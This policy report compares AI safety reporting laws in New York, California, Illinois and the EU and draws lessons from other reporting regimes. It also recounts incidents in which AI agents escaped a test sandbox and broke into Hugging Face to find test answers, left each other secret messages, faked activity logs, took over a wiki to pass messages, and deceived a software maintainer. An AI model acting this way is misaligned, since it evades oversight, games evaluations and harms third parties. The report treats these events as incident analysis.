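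Congress had never voted for this duty, so a president could end it by signing an order. The EPA, by contrast, had to publish a proposal before it could end greenhouse gas reporting. A final AI reporting rule would have been harder to remove, though the new Congress could have cancelled it, as Congress did with the SEC's payment disclosure rule in 2017. California and New York later wrote the same threshold, 10^26 operations, into state law.

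### How New York's governor rewrote a bill and signed it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. When Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, introduced it, he wrote that AI laboratories should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

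Only the plan and the incident reports reached the final vote. An earlier print of the bill, on the New York State Senate website, required a yearly independent audit with a published report and protected employees who raised concerns. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill. Bores explained that state labour law already covered most of the conduct in the employee section. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists both among the provisions the governor's amendments removed, but the version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither.

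A New York governor can veto a bill, sign it, or sign it in exchange for "chapter amendments", a second bill that the legislature agrees to pass to change the first. These amendments range from technical corrections to changes in a bill's basic intent, according to the watchdog group Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed or negotiated changes to 228 bills in 2025, or 27%, according to New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). The RAISE Act's sponsors had little bargaining power because legislators in Albany do not override vetoes, and the bill would also have died if Hochul had done nothing by the end of the year, as the privacy association IAPP notes.

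Hochul first proposed a text almost identical to California's SB 53, a weaker law that had passed a few months earlier. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators then won back their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed, as in California's law. They also required developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, where California asks how they "approach" it, and secured a new state office with broader powers.

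Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The legislature introduced the second bill on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The second bill repealed and replaced the whole original article. The law firm Alston & Bird had expected the original to take effect on 19 March, so the first version was apparently in force on paper for eight days.

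### What New York lost, kept and added

The table compares the bill as passed with the replacement text, which the New York State Senate also publishes.

| | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations; most duties only if yearly revenue is over $500 million | Lost for low-revenue developers; added for cheaper models |
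| What they publish | A safety protocol, with redactions | A safety framework, with redactions explained, and a report on each new model | Kept, with the model report added |
| Officials' access | Nearly unredacted protocol, on request | No express right; the developer keeps the full text for five years | Lost |
| Incident reports | 72 hours; no special secrecy | 72 hours; exempt from the public records law | Deadline kept; public access lost |
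| Safety duties | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm; safeguards; test records that others could replicate | Follow its own framework | Mostly lost |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | No separate report | Confidential summary every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Added |
| Registration | None | A statement every two years, including major owners, and a fee | Added |
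| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Cut by 90% |
| Start date | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Over nine months later |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules; attorney general still sues | Added |

The new revenue test exempts some developers that could build dangerous models from the main duties. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors, spends $300 million on computing to train one model and earns $40 million a year. Under the original text, it had to write and publish a full safety protocol. Under the amended text, it only has to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Schwab and colleagues argued that a reporting duty needs a consequence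 for failing to report, but the attorney general can't fine this start-up for ignoring even these duties, because the penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold.

The amendments also widened the law by dropping the requirement that a model's computing cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded more and more models as computing got cheaper. But the new text no longer covers models that a large developer makes by distillation unless their own training uses more than 10^26 operations. Distillation means training a smaller model to copy a larger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

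The change in who may read incident reports resembles the secrecy clause for European data centres, although this one went through an elected legislature. The original text had no secrecy clause, so a journalist could have requested a report under New York's Freedom of Information Law, and officials would have had to check whether one of that law's exceptions applied. Incident reports are now entirely exempt. From 2028 the office must write a yearly report with anonymised totals for the governor and legislative leaders. Some secrecy is reasonable because an early report on a security flaw could help attackers, but a delay or a case-by-case decision would have dealt with that.

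Much of the reports' usefulness came from the ban on releasing dangerous models, although the ban was not itself a reporting duty. Under the original text, the attorney general could have read the protocol almost in full and asked a court to stop a release. Under the amended text, a developer can publish an honest assessment of a serious risk and release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allows it. The developer can be fined for breaking its framework, which gives it a reason to write a loose one.

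The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the threshold for a large company. For the same company, the EU's maximum fine for breaching its general-purpose model duties is at least €15 million.

eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pushed hard for the changes. The timing doesn't prove that they caused them, and her complaint about vague duties had some merit, because "unreasonable risk" is hard to apply before a release. The companies had a second, quieter advantage. AI developers had already won concessions in California, and by starting from California's text Hochul brought those concessions into New York.

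### Does a conditional signature count as erosion?

The March text weakens the reporting duty compared with the law enacted in December. A developer could comply fully with the March text and still fall short of the December one, for example by not reporting a theft of model weights that injured nobody.

But Hochul signed only because the legislature had agreed to change the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her as writing, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill." Without the agreement there would probably have been no law. California's legislators made similar cuts to SB 53 before their final vote, and those don't count as erosion, so it would be odd to count New York's cuts as erosion just because they came in a second bill.

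The strongest reason to count the change anyway is that the first version came out of committee hearings and several public drafts, while the governor's staff, the sponsors and legislative leaders settled the second in private. But their agreement was political and did not legally bind the legislature. Members chose to pass the second bill, and if they had refused, the original would have stayed in force, with the ban and the $10 million fines.

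On balance, New York's amendments look more like the last stage of passing the law than like erosion, although the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) are right that they "dampened considerably" the bill's reach. The March 2026 text is therefore the fairer baseline for judging what the state does next. Relying on a single date can also be misleading, since news stories from June 2025 described duties that no developer has ever had to carry out.

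### California and Illinois

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, whose report SB 53 was meant to carry out. Like New York's law, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and a report on each new model, but it also protects employees who report dangers, which New York's does not.

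By the time the Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 11 September 2025, its authors had narrowed it in more than ten ways to meet opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists them:

- The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
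- Assessments of the risks of a company's internal use of its models became confidential summaries for state officials.
- The attorney general lost a power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.
- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.

Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and other trade associations wanted further changes.

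SB 53 gives California's regulator no general power to write rules like the one New York's office has over its whole law, as Cooley points out. A later administration therefore has few ways to weaken or strengthen SB 53 without going back to the legislature. The schedule for summaries of internal risks is less fixed. They are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", which the developer specifies itself in California but must propose to the office for approval in New York.

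Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's drafters had chosen 2030 as the start date for audits to give AI auditing time to grow as a profession, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

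Unlike a published framework, an audit requires someone outside the company to check whether the company does what it promises. Opponents also have more time to attack the audit requirement than any other provision. Like the PFAS report, it could be postponed before anyone has filed, and a shortage of qualified auditors would be a plausible reason.

### What New York has still to decide

New York's Department of Financial Services announced in September that registration under the RAISE Act would begin in November, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) opened the portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) found that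 the state had not said which companies had registered. The law requires the office to publish a list of them, so their names should become public. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Nobody yet knows what rules, if any, the office will write. The law allows rules "as needed" and sets no deadline. It also invites the office to consider asking for more material, such as information gathered after an incident or copies of the frameworks. Few of the laws in the earlier cases encouraged regulators to ask for longer reports.

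The same discretion can shorten them. If the office agreed to a yearly summary of internal risks instead of a quarterly one, it would receive a quarter as many without any change to the law, and outsiders might not notice because the summaries are confidential. Libgober found that companies gain most from early meetings with officials. This applies here too, because registration and the fee put the office in regular contact with the companies it regulates before it has proposed anything. The fee does help by making the office's budget less dependent on whether legislators keep funding it.

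The office may also pass reports to other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange them through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would give access to more officials but not to the public.

### One national standard

Congress or a court could still displace all three state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. By November, Republicans were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

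A president's order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court. One argument is that a state violates the First Amendment when it forces companies to publish safety plans. A court struck down the label required by the SEC's conflict minerals rule on similar grounds, but it left most of that rule's reporting requirements in place, and a framework a company writes in its own words is harder to challenge than a prescribed label. Another argument is that one state cannot regulate business nationwide. MultiState thinks New York's law is better protected against this argument than California's, since it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating in the state.

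In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In return, it would require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group said it did too little about advanced AI. By September members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), but none had overridden the state laws by early December.

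The industry argues for a single standard because a developer usually releases the same model in every state. After one accident it may have to notify several state offices on different deadlines, while its engineers are still working out what happened. Each new state law adds a form, a fee or an auditor. A federal agency could take one report and compare it with classified information on weapons or cyberattacks that a state financial regulator doesn't have.

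Complying with both states' rules on published documents has added little burden so far. New York copied most of California's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, as Cooley notes. Where the framework wording differs, New York requires more detail, so a document that satisfies New York should usually satisfy California too. Both states let their regulators accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal duty is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York's office must withdraw that permission if the federal duty later falls short. Companies could therefore file one incident report for the whole country without Congress overriding state law. Pre-emption would remove the condition that the federal duty be as strong as the states'.

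The sponsors of New York's law argue that states should not wait, and that a company's spending on computing is a better indicator of how dangerous its models are than its sales. Bores called SB 53 "merely a first step". In the amended law's findings, the legislature adds that developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them give consistent or sufficient information. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, the public would again have to rely on those voluntary documents.

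In exchange, the June draft would have required audits twice as often as Illinois does. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the audit reports would be published, because a report that only officials can read doesn't replace a framework that anyone can read. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the elections could also lead to a federal standard.

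## Which AI incidents must be reported, and who decides?

New York's legislators fought to keep a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a fifth of the time California allows. But both states define an incident the same way, and neither deadline applies to an event outside that definition. In August 2026, a California official told legislators that the definition did not cover the year's best-known AI incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

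### The definitions side by side

The EU's AI Act has one incident-reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The table compares both with the state laws.

| Duty | What counts | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National authority | No right to the report |
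| EU, systemic-risk models (Article 55 and the code of practice) | The same list; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No right to the report |
| California | Four events, listed below | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
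| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The same four events | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | Department of Financial Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists the four events, and New York's criteria are the same, as Davis Polk (2026) notes:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and a death or injury results.
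- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

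Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments before the final vote limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". New York's first version was broader. According to Mondaq, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user".

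The incident-reporting duty in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the duty has little to apply to before then. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance and a standard form in September 2025, and Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. Providers may send an incomplete first report and add to it later, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. According to DLA Piper (2025), companies have complained that many words in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance was meant to clarify them, but it expressly excludes incidents involving general-purpose models.

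For those models, the code of practice sets the deadlines. A company that signs it counts the days from when it learns that its model was involved in an incident. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a separate form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to advise against it.

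### The company decides first

Under all four duties, the company itself judges whether an event meets the definition, and usually nobody else knows enough to disagree. A provider of a high-risk system must decide whether its system caused the harm, or probably did. In California, a developer must decide whether it lost control of a model, a phrase the law does not define. The developer must also state in its report why the incident qualifies, so it has to reach a conclusion before filing.

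New York's wording gives developers less room to wait than California's. New York's 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has (quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could spend weeks on an internal inquiry before it accepts that it has discovered one.

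Developers' reporting is subject to some outside checks. Members of the public can report through the same confidential portal as developers, according to the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and California protects employees who report dangers. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review those from the public.

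California's office, unlike New York's, has no general power to write rules, so it can't correct a definition that turns out to be too narrow. Each year another department must recommend updates to the three definitions that determine what a frontier model is and which developers the law covers, but this duty doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident."

The public learns very little from incident reports because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The office's first summary is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. So few companies train models above the threshold that a summary detailed enough to be useful might reveal which company it describes.

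### One accident, three outcomes

Birch is an invented developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue. A hospital in Lyon uses an AI assistant that another company built on Birch's largest model. The assistant ignores an instruction and changes patients' medication records, and Birch learns of it at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. SB 53 covers "any" incident involving a developer's models and does not require the incident to happen in California.

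| What the error leads to | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses notice, and no patient suffers harm | Nothing due, unless the assistant also deceived Birch and showed a catastrophic risk | The same | Probably nothing due |
| A patient falls seriously ill | 16 March, if Birch had lost control of the model | 4 March, 9 a.m., on the same condition | 16 March |
| A patient dies | 16 March, on the same condition | 4 March, 9 a.m., on the same condition | 11 March |

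If the wrong records are still in use on Monday morning and could kill someone, both states shorten the deadline to 9 a.m. on 2 March.

Even after a death, Birch could argue that the assistant made an ordinary mistake and that nobody had lost control of it. If that were right, Birch would not have to report the death to either state. The EU's definition does not require a loss of control, and it covers incidents that led to the harm "directly or indirectly". But if the nurses notice the error in time, none of these laws requires a report to a regulator, even though other hospitals may be using the same model.

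### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models left the company's closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test and reached five customer datasets.

No one was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so California's law could apply only through the deception category. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions, although it was not yet known whether they had tried to hide it. The exclusion for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion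 more broadly, as placing the whole evaluation outside the law. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk", because limited damage to one company is far less serious than 50 deaths.

The state agreed that no report was due. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026). Two weeks later, investigators from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the deception condition easier to meet than it looked in July, but they do not settle whether the catastrophic risk condition was met.

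If OpenAI had to file a report, it was due by 5 August at the latest, 15 days after the company announced its role on 21 July. It might have been due sooner, because OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. In its own review, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". No filing in California is publicly known, but the state would have kept one confidential. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. New York's law was not yet in force.

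Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not apply to the break-in because no high-risk system was involved. It is less clear whether the duty for systemic-risk models applied. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably did not, because the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified services. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was internal and never released. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, does not seem to have been a pre-release model. If it was on sale in the EU, OpenAI could have had to report that model's part in the break-in.

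OpenAI has signed the code of practice, whose five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would then have expired on 26 July. The Commission heard about the break-in before the public did. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them in advance on incidents with their models. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also filed a formal report on Hugging Face.

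### The British test

Also in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and deceived the project's maintainer during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. The institute published its investigation in October and says no harm resulted.

This event fits the state definitions less well than the break-in did. No one was injured, and the model deceived an outsider, whereas the deception category covers only deception of the developer. California therefore did not require Anthropic to report it, although the company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In the EU, Anthropic could have owed the AI Office a report within five days of learning of the test, but only if the model was on the EU market and the attempt counted as a serious breach. It probably did not count, because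 it caused no harm. Britain had no general AI law requiring a report. No formal incident report on the test is publicly known, and the institute and Anthropic published their accounts voluntarily.

### What companies left out

OpenAI did file an EU report on another event. In spring 2026, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission later acknowledged receiving an incident report but would not say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company reported "without undue delay".

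Many incidents may go unreported. California's attorney general alleged in a November lawsuit that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Most of the incidents may have been minor, but the state learned of them through an investigation under general consumer protection and nuisance law rather than through the incident reports that SB 53 had introduced in January.

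According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI responds that every major laboratory has the same problem and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. Those reports contain far more than California's form, which has fields for a date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally. But OpenAI set the terms for the outside investigators, who could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Fifteen states then demanded more information, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026).

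### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Regulators in other fields have also had to choose between a broad definition and a manageable number of reports. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person watches the road, or automated driving, in which the car drives itself.

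A company had to report a crash within a day of learning about it if the system had been on in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, inflated an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies also reported minor crashes of self-driving cars once a month.

In about ten months, the agency received reports of 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, partly because its cars automatically send crash data to the company. A manufacturer that collects less data learns of fewer crashes and so reports fewer.

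NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. Companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if its only notable result was that a vehicle needed towing, and they had to report minor crashes of self-driving cars only if the damage was likely to exceed $1,000. The agency said it wanted to focus on critical safety information and remove unnecessary and duplicative requirements.

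The agency does not appear to have published a count of the reports this change removed. Comparing totals before and after June 2025 would be misleading, because the number of self-driving taxis was growing quickly. But the change clearly narrowed what is reported. For example, if a car on driver assistance hits a barrier and is towed away, but no airbag inflates and nobody goes to hospital, the crash no longer appears in the data. Since the reporting duty came from an agency order and not a statute, the baseline here is the 2021 order, and the change mildly weakened its rules on who must report and when.

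The order left companies little to interpret, since it is easy to tell whether an airbag inflated. Disputes have mostly been about how honest and detailed the reports are. In October 2023 a self-driving taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and the company's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. Tesla has marked its crash descriptions as confidential for years, so the public can see that a crash happened but not the company's account of it.

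### Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical sectors, such as power, water and hospitals, to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The law left CISA to define which companies and incidents it covers, and companies do not have to report under it until the agency finishes its rule.

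A rule that CISA proposed in April 2024 would have covered about 316,000 organisations and produced about 210,500 reports by 2033, at a combined cost of $2.6 billion to industry and government. Businesses objected that the definitions were too broad and that they already reported the same incidents to other agencies. The law required a final rule by October 2025, but the government moved the date to May 2026, saying it needed time to narrow the rule, reduce its burden and align it with other agencies' requirements.

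The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted in June that the country still had no settled definition, four years after the law passed. Without a final rule, CISA has received no compulsory reports. By its own estimate, it would have received about 26,000 a year if reporting had started in 2026 (210,500 ÷ 8 years). Some companies report voluntarily, but they choose what to include.

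The text of the duty has not narrowed, but, unlike with the PFAS report, each month of delay adds incidents that companies will never have to report. SB 53 avoided this problem by putting its definition in the statute, though only legislators can now change it.

### The medical device reports that nobody could see

Since the 1980s, medical device manufacturers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Individual reports go into a public database that doctors and researchers search for signs of safety problems. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead. It reasoned that its staff learned little from more individual reports of these problems, and that reviewing them left less time for new risks.

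The summaries went into an internal database. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone there since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the internal one held nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public records could easily have thought that staplers rarely failed.

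The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and released the old summaries, which covered about 5.7 million incidents. The agency had earlier counted about 41,000 reports on staplers from 2011 to March 2018. When it added the summaries and nine more months of reports, the count reached almost 110,000. For breast implants, the FDA had stopped accepting summaries in 2017. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that implant reports rose from about 200 a year to more than 4,500 that year and over 8,200 in the first half of 2018. The number rose because manufacturers were individually reporting incidents they would previously have summarised, not because the implants had become more dangerous.

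A replacement programme, which began in 2018, still accepts quarterly summaries, but only for malfunctions, and the FDA publishes them.

### Would broader duties bury the regulators?

The objection that broad definitions would swamp officials with trivial reports has some force. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, and no staff could study each one closely. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state did not design SB 53 to collect a report on every security breach at an AI company. A duty to report whenever a model does something its user did not ask for would be absurd on its own, because models misread ordinary requests all the time.

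The scale is much smaller in frontier AI, where a handful of companies train the models that these laws cover. If all 80 or so incidents that OpenAI acknowledged had happened in a single month, a duty to report every one would have produced fewer than three reports a day. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents but would have needed only one report. The number of reports will grow as companies run more agents, and an office with a few staff would eventually have to sort them by urgency. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) list that sorting among the choices California has to make early, and they also want the state to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents.

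To keep the burden down, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a brief notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the incident. It could report less urgent events as periodic totals, with fast deadlines only for emergencies. They also point out that if only a company's own risk assessment can trigger a report, the company can avoid reporting by testing less. A duty to report therefore needs some minimum duty to test. The FDA's experience supports the use of summaries, provided that the public can read them. Surgeons were misled because the database was hidden, and publishing the same summaries would have added little to the agency's burden.

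The vehicle order's approach is more practical than a longer list of harms because its triggers are facts that a company can check in minutes. An AI law could similarly require a report when an agent gains access to a computer outside its test environment, or when model weights leave the company's systems. The company would not first need to estimate the chance of 50 deaths. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly have met these criteria.

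OpenAI itself proposed something close to this in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". Since the conduct must meet both conditions, the proposal would cover the break-in but perhaps not the German wiki, where The Next Web found that nothing had been stolen. A federal bill described in *Congress moves at tech pace* goes further, with a 72-hour deadline and four triggers, three of which require no harm.

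## Which AI models are covered today, and what have their developers published?

The duties on the most capable AI models apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 and reserve most of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. South Korea also uses 10^26, but its government chose the number after parliament passed the law.

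Developers often keep the number of operations to themselves, so outsiders have to estimate which models the laws cover.

### How many models pass each threshold

The research group Epoch AI searched recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular open models, and by mid-2025 had found 33 models from 12 developers that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Huawei, ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had also passed that threshold.

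Epoch calculates a model's total training compute when the developer gives enough detail, such as the parameter count and dataset size. Otherwise it often infers the total from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch puts at 1.6 × 10^25 by this method, could therefore easily be under the EU threshold. Only nine of the 33 estimates count as high-precision.

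The list is well over a year old. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the number has grown at a steady rate from Epoch's 33 towards that range, there are now roughly 55 to 85.

Only two models on Epoch's list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Developers have released larger models since, so the number is probably higher now. The think tank Brookings wrote that training runs for existing models fell several orders of magnitude short of California's threshold. This conflicts with the figure for Grok-3, which is one of Epoch's more precise estimates. Brookings also estimated that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

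California's revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, and the law firm Steptoe thinks affiliates could include major investors. A laboratory with few sales is therefore covered if it belongs to a large company. Whether a start-up with wealthy backers is covered depends on how closely those backers control it.

### The same ability with less computing

The amount of computing used to train a model is a useful test for coverage because it rises with the model's ability and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But the relationship between computing and ability changes as training methods improve.

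Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the EU threshold. The start-up Inflection said that its later model, Inflection-2.5, came close to GPT-4's performance with 40% of the computing. That would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations (0.4 × 2.1 × 10^25), 16% below the threshold. The EU would therefore presume that GPT-4 carries systemic risk but would not presume this of Inflection-2.5, despite its similar reported performance.

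Epoch keeps Inflection-2.5 on its list, at exactly 10^25 operations, because it assumes the model needed at least as much computing as its weaker predecessor. The uncertainty in Epoch's estimates is clearer for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 operations. Epoch's method would have estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from the model's benchmark scores.

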